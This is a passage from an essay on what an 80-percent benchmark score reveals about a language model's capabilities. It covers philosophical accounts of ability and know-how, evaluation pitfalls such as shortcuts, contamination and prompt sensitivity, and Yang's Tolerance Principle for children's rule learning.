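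But suppose a company offers the model only with that setting. A customer could reasonably say that the product gets a fifth of the answers wrong and that nothing is interfering with it. Harding and Sharadin accept that the model's boundary is largely a matter of convention, and suggest that whatever stays fixed across all evaluations should count as part of the model. For agents, the usual boundary is wider. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, define such an agent as a language model plus a "harness", the code that builds its prompts, processes its answers and calls outside tools. If the harness sends every sum to a calculator, the agent can add even if the model inside it can't.

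### A conditional account of capability

Harding and Sharadin think an account of model capabilities should meet three requirements. One is that the more reliably a model does something, the stronger the evidence that it can do it. They imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. UNIFORM could, by luck, produce any answer a real model gives, so giving a single right answer can't be enough to have a capability.

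The account should also separate having a capability from showing it, so that a failure under one prompt doesn't prove the model lacks the capability. These two requirements suggest a simple definition: a model can do a task if it does the task reliably under at least some conditions. Harding and Sharadin believe most practitioners already use this definition.

This definition fails to meet their remaining requirement, non-coincidence. Kevin might label every vase correctly because he has seen them all before and remembers the labels. Or he might be picking out the damaged vases in a collection where those happen to be the forgeries. He would be reliable in either case, but not because he can detect forgeries. Similarly, a model given the prompt "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" might answer 57. The answer is correct, but it isn't evidence that the model can add.

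To exclude such cases, Harding and Sharadin adapt an old idea about human abilities, the conditional analysis, which philosophers associate with G. E. Moore. In its simplest form, it says that you are able to do something if you would do it if you tried. Austin's putt is a problem for this simple form, because he tried and missed. Harding and Sharadin's version requires only reliable success, so it allows for an occasional miss. It also replaces trying with something that a tester can check:

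A model can do a task if and only if there are some background conditions under which, reliably across questions, it succeeds whenever the best explanation of its output is that it was directed at doing the task.

They call this condition "trying" for convenience, without claiming that models have intentions. A good explanation of an output should predict how the model would have answered a different question, which gives them a two-part test. Suppose a model answers "What is 23 + 34?" with 57. If it is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change its answer, but rewording the question as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" should leave it at 57. An output counts as an attempt at addition if it passes both parts.

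The prompt to output 57 fails the first part, because the model would still output 57 if 23 were changed to 24. Harding and Sharadin also consider a prompt to output a random number between 50 and 60, whatever the question. The model could output 57 by luck, but this prompt fails the second part, since replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" would probably change the number.

The tester has to choose the changes carefully. Changing 23 + 34 to 24 + 33 alters both numbers but leaves the correct answer at 57. The example also involves no carrying, so a model that added each column separately and dropped any carried digit would answer 57, then 58 for 24 + 34, and 57 again for the reworded question. It would pass both parts of the test but still make the child's mistake on 27 + 35. If four in five of the sums on a test needed no carrying, this model would score 80 percent. Harding and Sharadin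 acknowledge that to exclude another explanation, a tester needs questions on which the two explanations predict different answers. In practice, the tester has to think of the other explanation before writing those questions.

They also acknowledge that the test doesn't suit every task. In translation, for example, almost any change to the wording changes what the model has to translate, so there may be no irrelevant changes to make. A test of behaviour also can't separate two capabilities that always produce the same behaviour. They suggest that testers may sometimes have to examine the model's internals.

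### From attempts to a verdict

The definition leads to a procedure for deciding whether a model has a capability:

1. Decide what will count as success at the task, and write many questions.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, such as different prompts.
3. Run every question under each set.
4. Use a test chosen in advance to decide which outputs were attempts at the task, and discard the others.
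5. If the model reliably succeeded on its attempts under at least one set of conditions, conclude that it has the capability. If there is no such set, conclude that it doesn't.

Discarding responses that aren't attempts at the task can change what a score of 80 percent means. A pretrained model may respond to an arithmetic question by writing another one, as if it were continuing an exam paper. If a model failed 20 of 100 questions and 15 of those failures were like this, the procedure would discard the 15, leaving 80 successes in 85 attempts, or 94 percent. If all 20 were wrong sums that counted as attempts, the figure would still be 80 percent. Harding and Sharadin suggest that solved examples in the prompt help partly by getting a model to attempt the right task, while writing out steps raises its chance of success when it attempts the task.

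Discarding outputs can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose a model gives the right sum 80 percent of the time, whatever the question, and its wrong answers vary from one attempt to the next. If the tester asks 100 questions and rewords each one once, about 64 of the 80 right answers will come up again, but hardly any of the 20 wrong ones will. The test for attempts would discard nearly all the mistakes along with 16 right answers, and the model would seem almost perfect. Harding and Sharadin say the evidence is weaker when fewer outputs count as attempts. That would make a tester cautious about this result but wouldn't correct it. A better test would use several rewordings, so that one random error didn't disqualify an attempt.

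Under this definition, a model has a capability if *any* conditions would bring out reliable success, but a tester can try only a few. Failing to find such conditions is evidence against the capability, and the evidence is stronger when the search is more thorough.

The conditional analysis has a further problem. Suppose further training made a model unable ever to attempt hate speech, under any prompt. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but we would probably say that it had lost the capability. A similar objection concerns people, such as a dancer who gets so nervous when she tries to dance that she can only flail about. Harding and Sharadin mention a possible repair, which requires that there be some action the model could realistically take that would typically lead to success if attempted.

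### How much reliability is enough

Harding and Sharadin let the threshold for reliability vary with the capability and don't give a figure. They point out that a harmful capability, such as writing hate speech, might be worrying even if the model showed it in only one situation. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether 80 percent accuracy on addition is enough. Two people could agree on which outputs were attempts, which conditions were best and how many attempts succeeded, and still disagree about whether the model can add.

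The hate speech example involves two reasons for a low threshold. One is that even rare outputs are worrying when they do a lot of harm, but that harm has no bearing on whether the model can produce them. The other reason does concern ability: a single slur can show that a model is able to produce one. Being able to add covers a large range of sums, so one correct sum is poor evidence of it. Addition therefore needs a higher threshold, though this doesn't settle whether 80 percent is high enough.

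One response is that no single threshold exists, because ability comes in degrees. Jaster (2020) defends the "success view" in *Agents’ Abilities*. On the basic version of this view, someone has the ability to do something if they do it in a sufficient proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to. These include situations that never happen, so the ability doesn't depend only on the person's past record.

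Jaster also covers abilities that don't require an intention, such as digesting food or hearing. For these, she replaces the intention with a trigger, such as eating, to which the behaviour is a successful response. She writes about people and other agents, but the version with triggers would be easier to apply to a language model, because nobody would have to decide whether the model intended anything. A question could be the trigger and a correct answer the successful response.

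Jaster distinguishes two ways of being better at something. One is reliability. A weather forecaster who is right nine times in ten is better than one who is right half the time. The other is the quality of the result. A forecaster who gets the weather exactly right each time is better than one who gets it roughly right each time. How much each matters depends on the task. We usually judge archers by how often they hit the target and pianists by how well they play. An accuracy score measures only reliability, so a model gets no more credit for missing a sum by one than for missing it by thousands.

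The word "sufficient" in the success view seems to bring back the question of a threshold, and Jaster answers that the context sets it. She compares ability with height. Someone may call a small boy tall because he is taller than his kindergarten friends, while someone else says he isn't tall because he can't reach the window sill. Both can be right because they are using different standards. Similarly, when asked to move a car across an empty car park, a poor driver might truthfully say that she can drive, but when asked to take it through a crowded city, she might truthfully say that she can't.

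On the success view, two people who disagree about whether a model that scores 80 percent "can add" might both be right. The model can add well enough for someone who wants rough totals and will check each one, but not for someone who will put its sums straight into a company's accounts. They agree about how reliable the model is, so it is sensible to state both the score and the purpose. However, an official who has to decide whether a model has a capability still needs a cut-off, and the success view provides one only if the purpose does.

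The success view and Harding and Sharadin's account also treat test conditions differently. Suppose a model gets 99 percent of sums right with one unusual prompt and 60 percent with every ordinary one. Harding and Sharadin would look for the best conditions and conclude that the model has the capability, provided the unusual prompt doesn't give the answers away. On Jaster's view, the answer depends on which situations are relevant. If they include the ordinary prompts that most people use, the model's ability to add is much less impressive. Neither answer is a mistake, but the first is better for learning the most a model could do and the second for learning what to expect from it in ordinary use.

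### Whether a model can know addition "at 80 percent"

If ability comes in degrees, perhaps knowledge does too, and "the model knows addition at 80 percent" could be literally true. Philosophers usually treat knowledge of a fact as all or nothing. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle observed that a boy can have partial knowledge of the counties of England, by knowing some and not others, but can't partly know that Sussex is an English county. Ryle thought knowing *how* to do something was different, because we do say that someone partly knows how to do a thing. He concluded that know-how is a kind of ability rather than knowledge of facts.

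Pavese argues that this way of speaking is misleading, and that know-how may be all or nothing. In her example, Gianni knows a recipe for tagliatelle al ragù, and John has learned from him how to knead the pasta but not how to make the sauce. We would say that John partly knows how to make the dish. On Pavese's account, he fully knows one part of an answer to the question of how to make it and doesn't know the other part at all, so there is no need for a state of half-knowing. When one person knows how to do something better than another does, she explains the difference by the quality of the answers they know. For example, one cook's recipe might be more precise or more likely to work.

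Pavese's account offers two readings of a score of 80 percent on addition. The model might know part of the method, such as how to add the columns but not how to carry. It then partly knows how to add, but the score doesn't measure how much of the method it knows, because the score changes with the share of sums that need carrying. Or the model might fully know a poor method that gives the right answer 80 percent of the time. It would be more accurate to say that this model knows a way to get most sums right than that it knows most of addition.

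A model may also have the correct method but not always carry it out. Pavese's account can allow for this. She argues that knowing how to do something only requires success in a high enough proportion of closely similar circumstances, which need not be all or even most of them, and that the proportion can vary from task to task. She bases this on an account of dispositions by David Manley and Ryan Wasserman (2007). A disposition is a tendency such as fragility, and on this kind of account a glass can be fragile without breaking every time someone drops it. Pavese's home-run hitter, who succeeds 9 percent of the time, may therefore fully know how to hit a home run. If so, we can't tell how much someone knows from how often they succeed.

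Other philosophers think that know-how itself comes in degrees. *Gradable know-how* replies to Pavese that people can differ not only in how many answers they know and how good those answers are, but also in how reliably they would do a task given their normal constitution. In *The Puzzle of Learning by Doing and the Gradability of Knowledge-How*, Piñeros Glasscock points out that we learn to cook by cooking, which seems to require that we already know how to cook. He thinks the best solution to this puzzle is that know-how comes in degrees. *On the gradability of knowledge how* (2024) proposes grading know-how by a person's motor representations, but that would be hard to apply to a system that only produces text.

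Even if these philosophers are right, it doesn't follow that a percentage measures the degree. We can say that one person knows how to cook better than another without saying that he knows 80 percent of cooking. Jaster's view comes closest to making the number literal, since reliability there depends on the proportion of possible situations that end in success. If the items on a test fairly represented the relevant situations, a score of 80 percent would estimate that proportion. But two models with the same reliability could still differ in whether they had the rule. "Knows addition at 80 percent" is therefore best taken as shorthand for either "knows part of how to add" or "usually adds correctly", and it's better to say which.

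### Luck, memory and large numbers

Three imaginary systems, each scoring 80 out of 100 on addition, show how these accounts differ. The first, UNIFORM, got its score by luck. If it picked each single-token answer at random from 50,000 tokens, the chance of scoring 80 would be less than one in 10³⁵⁰.

The argument from error leads to the correct conclusion that UNIFORM doesn't know addition, but it would fail if UNIFORM had been luckier still and made no mistakes on the 100 sums, instead of 20. The other accounts don't depend on mistakes in the run. On Jaster's view, the lucky run is only one of a huge number of possible situations, and UNIFORM fails in nearly all the others. On Harding and Sharadin's, the right answers don't count as attempts at addition, because rewording a question would almost certainly change the output.

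Now suppose a model has memorised the answers to 80 of the 100 sums from its training data and can't do any others. The test for attempts is less decisive here. If the tester changes 23 + 34 to 24 + 34, the model may well give a different answer, as the test requires, but that answer will probably be wrong, so the tester has to check it. Rewording the question might also expose the memorisation, though Harding and Sharadin admit that it's unclear how much rewording would be enough.

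Memorisation doesn't always rule out a capability. Harding and Sharadin say that an auctioneer could employ Kevin to detect forgeries if he only ever had to deal with vases he had seen before. He would have the ability in that job without having it in general. If he had memorised every Ming vase in existence, they would say that he could detect forgeries in general. By the same reasoning, a model that had memorised the sums of all 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers would be able to add two-digit numbers, even if it knew no rule for doing so. The argument from error would not reveal the memorisation, because the model would make no mistakes on two-digit sums. A test of two-digit addition can therefore show that a model has the capability, but not that it knows a rule.

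The hardest case is a system that gets every sum right when the numbers have up to eight digits and every sum wrong when they are longer. It would score 80 percent on a test that used lengths from one to ten digits equally often, 40 percent if the lengths ran from one to twenty, and 100 percent if they stopped at eight. There is no longest number, so there is no natural range, and "a sufficient proportion of the relevant situations" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies which numbers are relevant. The system can add up a shop's daily takings, and Harding and Sharadin would call this an ability specific to that setting.

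Whether the system knows the *rule* depends on why it fails at nine digits. People who know how to add also make more mistakes as numbers get longer, and we blame their memory or attention because they can do longer sums with pencil and paper. If the system can add nine-digit numbers when it has room to write out the steps, the same explanation is plausible. If that explanation is right, its failures were failures of performance, and step 3 of the argument from error is false. If it can't get past eight digits under any condition a tester can think of, there is much less reason to think it knows a rule that covers all numbers. It is then more accurate to say that it can add numbers of up to eight digits, and a user can use that description to decide which sums to check.

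## How scores overstate and understate what a model can do

Psychologists call a test valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. The methods they use to check this, known as validity theory, can be applied to benchmarks too. A score of 80 percent can overstate a model's capability if the model got some items right without having the capability, or understate it if the model got some wrong despite having it.

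### What a score needs before it counts as evidence

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) treat validity as a property of how someone interprets a score, rather than of the test itself. The same score can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. They adapt a four-step procedure from educational testing. The tester states exactly what they want to infer, lists the conditions under which the inference would hold, collects evidence for and against each condition, and limits the claim to what the evidence supports.

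The most modest inference from a score is that the model would do about as well on new items of the same kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions sufficient to justify it. The test items must be independent of the model, so developers can't have trained it on them. The items must also be independent draws from a single population, and there must be enough of them. A confidence interval addresses only the last condition.

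People usually want to infer more from a score than how well the model did on the test. Suppose a model scores 80 percent on subject-verb agreement in sentences generated from templates. Someone might conclude that it would also do well on sentences from newspapers, which Freiesleben and Zezulka would call an extrapolation, or that it has grasped agreement in general, which they would call a conceptualization. The second claim needs evidence that no simpler rule would have produced the same answers. It also needs evidence about what caused the failures, since some may be due to the test's format.

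### Right answers from a simpler rule

In a natural language inference test, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right by assuming that a premise implies any sentence made from the premise's words. But with the same hypothesis, this shortcut gives the wrong answer if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge".

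McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, checked how well this shortcut works on MNLI, a large collection of inference examples. Of the training examples where it applies, 2,158 supported it and 261 contradicted it, so a model that used it would be right on 89 percent of them. They then generated 30,000 new items, called HANS, to test this shortcut and two narrower versions of it. The shortcuts gave the right answer on half of these items.

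BERT, a pretrained model from Google, scored 84 percent on MNLI's own test items after it was fine-tuned on MNLI. On HANS, where guessing would score 50 percent, it scored 95, 99 and 98 percent on the three groups of items where the shortcuts worked, but only 16, 4 and 16 percent on the three groups where they failed. When the hypothesis swapped the subject and object, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor", BERT got every item wrong.

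The difference between the two halves is better evidence of a shortcut than a low overall score would be. BERT averaged about 55 percent over the six groups, which on its own would look like guessing. People recruited online also found the items hard, averaging 76 percent, but they did about equally well on both halves.

These failures don't show that the pretrained model lacked the necessary knowledge. McCoy and colleagues note that BERT did well on other tests that require telling subjects from objects. They think the MNLI examples failed to teach it how to use that information for inference. After they added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, BERT scored 100 percent on every group. But when they left out the passive sentences that implied their hypotheses and kept those that didn't, BERT got all of the omitted kind wrong. It had probably learned a new shortcut, that a passive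 premise never implies the hypothesis.

BLiMP's grammar items may also be open to shortcuts. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* reports results for crude handwritten rules, one for each of BLiMP's 67 sets of items, that look only at the position of words or the presence of particular words. The rules averaged 84.35 percent, higher than GPT-2's 81.5 percent and not far below the 88.6 percent of individual human judges. On Zorro, a similar benchmark with a simpler vocabulary, such rules averaged 93.97 percent and solved 14 of the 23 sets perfectly. For one of those sets, the rule only had to choose the sentence whose third-last word was "the".

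GPT-2 didn't necessarily use rules like these. The people who wrote them could look at the items and choose a different rule for each set. On BLiMP's agreement items, the subject is always the first noun, so matching the verb to the first noun would work equally well with or without another noun between them. GPT-2 did much worse when a noun of the opposite number came between them, which suggests that it wasn't simply using this rule. Still, the handwritten rules show that a score in the 80s on BLiMP doesn't require a grasp of grammatical structure. A better test of agreement would include sentences such as "Near the gardens the dog sleeps", where the first noun isn't the subject.

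### Clues in the wording

Sometimes the wording of a test item gives away the answer. In the Winograd Schema Challenge, a model has to decide what a pronoun refers to, such as "it" in "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large". Each sentence has a twin in which changing one word, here "large" to "small", changes the answer. The task is meant to require common sense about the world.

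Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, tested RoBERTa-large, a model similar to BERT, after fine-tuning it on about 40,000 items of the same kind from the WinoGrande collection. It scored 89.7 percent on the Winograd sentences. They then removed the information needed to answer, in one version by deleting the trophy and the suitcase from the sentence, and in another by keeping only "because it is too large". The model still had to choose between the trophy and the suitcase. People would have to guess, but the model was right 60.7 percent of the time in the first version and 64.9 percent in the second.

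Clues of this kind can come from ordinary associations between words. One Winograd sentence says that Sam broke his ankles and is walking with crutches, but that "they" should soon be unnecessary. The word "unnecessary" goes better with crutches than with ankles, so a model can answer without following the story. However, a model that used only the clues in these fragments would score around 65 percent, not 90. The rest of the score could come from common sense, memorised sentences or clues that only the full sentence contains.

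Elazar and colleagues also used a stricter score, which gives a point only if the model gets both sentences in a twin pair right. Random guessing would score 25 percent. RoBERTa-large scored 79.4 percent on the Winograd sentences and 58.5 percent on WinoGrande, whose makers had tried to filter out clues.

Several models were tested without fine-tuning to find out what they had learned from pretraining alone. A model had to choose between "large" and "small" to complete a sentence such as "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because the trophy is too …". Each sentence had a twin with the opposite answer, in this case one ending "because the suitcase is too …". The best model, ALBERT-xxlarge, completed 78.8 percent of the Winograd sentences correctly and got both sentences right in 57.6 percent of the pairs. On WinoGrande, the figures were 58.7 and 20.8 percent.

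Elazar and colleagues conclude that pretrained models perform at random, because they trust WinoGrande more than the older Winograd sentences. That conclusion seems too strong, since ALBERT-xxlarge still got both twins right 54.8 percent of the time on the Winograd sentences left after removing those that people had identified as containing clues. Its WinoGrande result also doesn't look like random guessing, which would get both twins right about 25 percent of the time. A model that always preferred "large" to "small" would get exactly one twin right in every pair, scoring 50 percent on single sentences and zero on pairs. A pair score below 25 percent therefore suggests that the model often had a fixed preference like this.

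### Memorised questions

If a benchmark's questions and answers were in a model's training data, the model may be able to recall them. Researchers call this contamination, and it violates the first of Freiesleben and Zezulka's conditions. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, looked for contamination in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 academic and professional subjects. They searched the web for 513 of its questions and flagged the 13.8 percent for which the results contained the correct answer and enough of the question's text.

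Finding a question online doesn't prove that a model memorised it, but we can work out how much memorisation could raise a score. If a model scored 80 percent and had memorised the answers to all of the flagged questions, it would still have got about 77 percent of the others right. Contamination at that rate would matter for a close comparison between two models, but it couldn't by itself explain most of a high score. The true rate could be higher, since developers' training data may include copies that a web search misses.

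Reddy and Karmakar also had GPT-4o reword 100 other MMLU questions without changing the correct answers, once by paraphrasing them and once by replacing the names of key people or things with descriptions. Six models averaged 61.5 percent on the originals, 56.4 percent on the paraphrases, and 54.5 percent on the versions with descriptions. Qwen3-235B fell from 83.3 percent on the originals to 68.8 percent on the versions with descriptions. GPT-4o scored higher on its own paraphrases (67.7 percent) than on the originals (58.8 percent).

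These results are weak evidence of memorisation. DeepSeek-R1 scored 29 percent on the original questions, barely above chance. That is implausibly low for such a capable model and may mean the scoring went wrong. The paper also gives two different averages for these questions, 61.5 and 66.0 percent. And a description can be harder to understand than a name, so accuracy could fall even if nobody had trained the models on the original questions.

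In a third test, models guessed a missing word in a question and got it exactly right 47 percent of the time on average. Reddy and Karmakar count this as a sign of memorisation, but language models are trained to predict words and may be able to work out the missing one. The models also reproduced a missing *wrong* answer option word for word 14 percent of the time, which is more suspicious, though they could have inferred some of these from the other options.

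### Success on one kind of question

A model can also do well on one kind of question about a concept and badly on another. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tests of seven models on 32 concepts. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time, but often failed when they had to classify examples, generate new ones or edit them. The paper defines the "potemkin rate" as the share of wrong answers a model gives about concepts it has defined correctly, and reports high rates for every model and subject area.

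If a student gives a good definition of a concept, a teacher can reasonably expect the student to recognise examples of it. The same inference is riskier for a language model, because its training data probably included many definitions of the concept. A test that asks only for definitions could therefore be valid for students but overstate what models can do.

A model with a potemkin rate above zero may still have some grasp of the concept. A model that applied a concept correctly 80 percent of the time, for example, would have a potemkin rate of 20 percent. *Potemkin Understanding* also uses a stricter standard, under which a model understands a concept only if it correctly answers ten further questions about using it. A model with an independent 80 percent chance of answering each question correctly would meet that standard only about 11 percent of the time.

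Other tests change a familiar rule. In an example from Ananya's *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, GPT-4 had to add 27 and 62 in base 9, where carrying starts at nine instead of ten and the answer is 100. It did better than chance on such problems but much worse than on ordinary addition. This suggests at least some of its skill depended on the familiar form of the task. Many people who can add would also make more mistakes in base 9, so the drop doesn't show that GPT-4 had merely memorised sums.

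### Failures caused by the test

Scores can also be too low because of what Hu and Frank call "task demands", which are features of a test that make it harder in ways unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, putting sums into stories adds a task demand to an arithmetic test, because the model also has to work out which sum to do. Using larger numbers makes the test harder without adding a task demand, because handling them is part of arithmetic.

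Hu and Frank expected such demands to hurt weaker models more, as they do younger children. In four areas, they measured the gap between scores on an easier and a harder test of the same ability. The gap shrank significantly with model size for number patterns, word prediction and grammar. In the fourth area, puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, the effect wasn't statistically significant. The Pythia models, which had far less training data than the others, often didn't fit the pattern.

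For the number patterns and puzzles, choosing between given answers was easier than writing an answer. Luck could explain part of that gap, since guessing works much better when the options are given. The grammar results avoid this problem because chance accuracy was 50 percent for both methods. For word prediction, Hu and Frank compared the probability of the correct word with and without a question about which word was most likely to come next, so lucky guesses didn't matter there either. The grammar and word prediction results are therefore better evidence that a test can understate what a weaker model knows.

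Comparisons with people can be unfair for similar reasons. Hu and Frank cite Andrew Lampinen, who has criticised comparisons in which people had practised the task and models had not. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt is roughly equivalent to practice. Whether a model falls short of "human performance" also depends on which people took the test. McCoy and colleagues excluded 105 of their 200 online participants for getting at least one very easy control item wrong. The other 95 averaged 76 percent, while three linguists averaged 97 percent.

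### How much the prompt can change

A user called janus gave an early example of prompt sensitivity in a comment on nostalgebraist's blog post *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021). The task was to sort five whole numbers. GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, got 28 percent of the lists right when the prompt described the task in ordinary English and 50 percent when it included ten solved examples. With a prompt written like documentation for the programming language Python, and no examples, it got 76 percent right.

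The comment doesn't include the number of lists janus tried, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But a random ordering of five different numbers has a 1 in 120 chance of being right, so even 28 percent is far above chance. Someone who used only the plain description could have concluded that GPT-3 mostly couldn't sort, even though its accuracy with the Python prompt was close to 80 percent.

janus argued that GPT-3 must have learned to sort such lists and sometimes failed to use what it had learned, because the Python prompt added no information about how to sort. nostalgebraist replied that GPT-3 probably had no general sorting procedure. On this view, it had compressed memories of many programming tutorials with short lists before and after sorting, and combining these memories usually gave the right order. The Python prompt worked better because it resembled the tutorials.

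Both explanations fit the three percentages, but they make different predictions about lists that rarely appear in tutorials. If GPT-3 had a general procedure, the Python prompt should also have helped with longer lists and unusual kinds of items. If it relied on memories of tutorials, its accuracy should have dropped sharply on these. Testing such lists would be more useful than trying more prompts on the same short ones.

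### Whether the best score is the fair one

A bad prompt can hide an ability. If a model sorts 76 percent of lists correctly with one prompt and 28 percent with another, the lower score seems like a poor measure of its ability. On Harding and Sharadin's account, a model has a capability if it succeeds reliably under at least some conditions. It therefore makes sense to try several prompts, but the highest score can still be misleading.

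Reporting the best score from several prompts can overstate a model's accuracy because some prompts score higher by luck. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80 percent with every prompt, and a tester tries 20 prompts on 100 items. If the errors under different prompts are independent, the best score will be about 87 percent on average. The tester can avoid this by choosing the best prompt on one set of items and reporting its score on another.

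The other problem is that a prompt can supply part of the solution. "Answer with a number only" specifies the form of the answer, whereas "Add the units first, then carry any ten to the next column" gives the model a method for adding. Solved examples are harder to classify because they can both clarify what the tester wants and teach a pattern. nostalgebraist and janus agreed that a test with a carefully written prompt measures the model together with the person who wrote the prompt.

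A tester can check how much the instructions contribute by replacing the real task with an invented one. If a model adds well only when the prompt explains carrying, the tester could explain an equally complicated made-up operation on numbers. If the model does just as well on that, its success at addition may show an ability to follow instructions rather than the prior knowledge of addition that the tester set out to measure.

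The best score fairly measures what a model can do if the same prompt works on new items and leaves the substance of the task to the model.

### Which follow-up test to use

Each explanation of a score of 80 percent predicts something different about a further test:

| Possible explanation | Follow-up test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model used a simpler rule | Write items on which the rule gives the wrong answer | Accuracy falls far below chance on those items |
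| The wording contained clues | Remove the information needed to answer | Accuracy stays above chance |
| The model memorised items | Reword old items and new ones written after its training | Accuracy falls on the old items but not on the new ones |
| The model can handle only one kind of question | Test definitions, examples and uses of the same concept | Accuracy is high on one kind and much lower on the others |
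| The format caused failures | Test the same items in a simpler format with the same chance level | Accuracy rises |
| The prompt was unsuitable | Choose a better prompt on some items and try it on others | Accuracy also rises on the other items |

If a model's accuracy on old questions falls from 80 to 70 percent after rewording, the model may have memorised them, which would make the original score too high. Or the new wording may be harder to understand, which would make the second score too low. Rewording new questions of similar difficulty helps to separate these explanations. If accuracy falls by ten points on those as well, memorisation can't explain that drop, because the model has never seen them.

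More than one explanation can be true of the same score. A model might score 80 percent on a 100-item test after getting ten items right only from memory and failing ten others only because of an awkward format. The two errors would cancel out, so the model could do 80 of the items, but not exactly the 80 it got right. A tester who checked only for memorisation would lower the estimate to 70 percent, and one who checked only the format would raise it to 90 percent.

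## Whether children learn rules all at once

The idea that a model either knows a rule or doesn't may be appealing partly because it matches a familiar picture of how children learn. In this picture, a child who has learned to add "-ed" for the past tense can do it with any verb, even one she has never heard, while a child who hasn't learned the rule can only repeat the past-tense forms she has memorised. If these are the only two possibilities, a score of 80 percent seems to come from memorisation alone.

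Linguists call a rule productive when the learner extends it to new cases. According to one theory, a child at any given time either has a productive rule and applies it generally, or has no rule and relies on memorised cases. Friedman, Harnad and Shi (2026) tested this theory on a small language model in *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning*. They describe learning under the theory as "quantal", meaning that it has no intermediate levels.

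### Three versions of the claim

Learning a rule "all at once" could mean that a child goes from lacking the rule to having it within days rather than months. It could also mean that a child tested today would extend the rule either to every suitable new word or to none. Or it could mean that a child who has the rule applies it correctly almost every time.

Sudden learning, all-or-nothing generalisation and near-perfect use need not occur together. A child might realise one afternoon that "-ed" goes on verbs in general, and be willing to put it on any new verb, yet leave it off half the time for the next year because she is busy working out what to say. Another child might extend the ending to a few more verbs each week and reach near-perfect use without any sudden change.

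We could conclude from a score of 80 percent that a child lacks the rule only if children who know a rule use it almost perfectly. Much of the evidence that people cite for learning all at once concerns the other two versions of the claim.

### Evidence for a sudden step

In 1958 Jean Berko showed children a drawing of an invented creature, told them it was a "wug", and then showed them two. Of the children aged five and over, 97 percent said "wugs", as did 76 percent of the younger ones. These children can't have memorised the plural, because Berko had made up the word.

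Children's mistakes suggest that they treat "-ed" as a general rule and irregular patterns as facts about particular verbs. Yang (2018), in *Three Equations*, describes recordings of a boy known as Adam that began when he was two years and three months old. Whenever Adam put an irregular verb in the past tense, he got it right, until at two years and eleven months he said "What dat feeled like?" Adults don't say "feeled", so he must have added the ending himself. Children hardly ever extend irregular patterns like this, such as by saying "wope" for "wiped". Schuler, Yang and Newport (2016), in *Testing the Tolerance Principle*, cite rates of about 8 percent for errors like "feeled" and at most 0.2 percent for errors that copy an irregular pattern.

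Karen Wynn found in the early 1990s that children who can recite the numbers to ten may still be unable to hand over three toys when asked. They learn what "one", "two" and "three" mean separately, over many months. Then they seem to grasp that counting a set tells you how many things are in it, and they can hand over larger numbers without learning each one.

### The Tolerance Principle

Irregular verbs raise the question of how a child can learn a rule that has so many exceptions. The linguist Charles Yang has proposed a precise answer, the Tolerance Principle. *A User’s Guide to the Tolerance Principle* derives it from the time it would take to find the right form of a word, assuming that a speaker searches a mental list one word at a time, starting with the most frequent.

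Suppose a child knows N verbs, of which e are exceptions to the past-tense rule. She could store all N past-tense forms in a single list. Or she could store only the exceptions and apply the rule to the rest, but then for every regular verb she has to check all e exceptions before applying the rule. Yang proposes that children choose whichever arrangement is faster on average.

The averages depend on how often each word comes up. Yang assumes Zipf's law, by which the second most common word occurs half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. If H_N stands for 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N, the average numbers of steps are:

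without a rule: N / H_N

with a rule: (e/N) × (e/H_e) + (1 − e/N) × e

The rule saves time when there are few exceptions and wastes it when there are many. To find the point where the two averages are equal, Yang replaces H_N with the natural logarithm of N, which is a good substitute when N is large. The result is that a rule is productive if and only if:

e ≤ N / ln N

With 16 items the limit is 5.77, so a rule can have five exceptions but not six. With 100 items it is about 21.7. The limit falls as a share of the total, from about 40 percent of 10 items to under 12 percent of 5,000, so a child with a small vocabulary can form a rule despite a larger proportion of exceptions than a child with a large one can.

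Yang counted 1,022 past-tense verbs in five million words of speech to children, and 127 of them were irregular. Yang's limit for a rule covering that many verbs is 147 exceptions, so children should extend "-ed" to new verbs. Of eight verbs ending in "-ing", only "ring", "sing" and "spring" change to "-ang". The other five exceed the limit of 3.8 exceptions, so children shouldn't extend that pattern, and they rarely do.

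The principle could also explain how gradual experience produces a sudden change. Common verbs are often irregular. Among the 200 most frequent past-tense verbs in the same speech, 76 are irregular, about twice the limit. A young child would therefore have to memorise every form at first, and the rule would appear once she had learned enough regular verbs. Adam had used 300 verbs by the time he said "feeled", and 57 of them were irregular, slightly more than the limit of about 53. Yang suggests that the recordings missed some of Adam's regular verbs. About 31 more would have brought him within the limit. That is plausible, but because the true count is unknown, Adam's case can't confirm the exact threshold.

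A child can also lose a rule in this theory. Young children say things like "I said her no", on the model of "I gave her a book". Yang found that 30 of the 40 most frequent verbs with a suitable meaning allow this construction, so the 10 exceptions fall within the limit of 10.8. Of the top 50, 16 don't allow it, which exceeds the limit of 12.8. As children learn more verbs, they should stop applying the rule generally and remember which verbs allow it.

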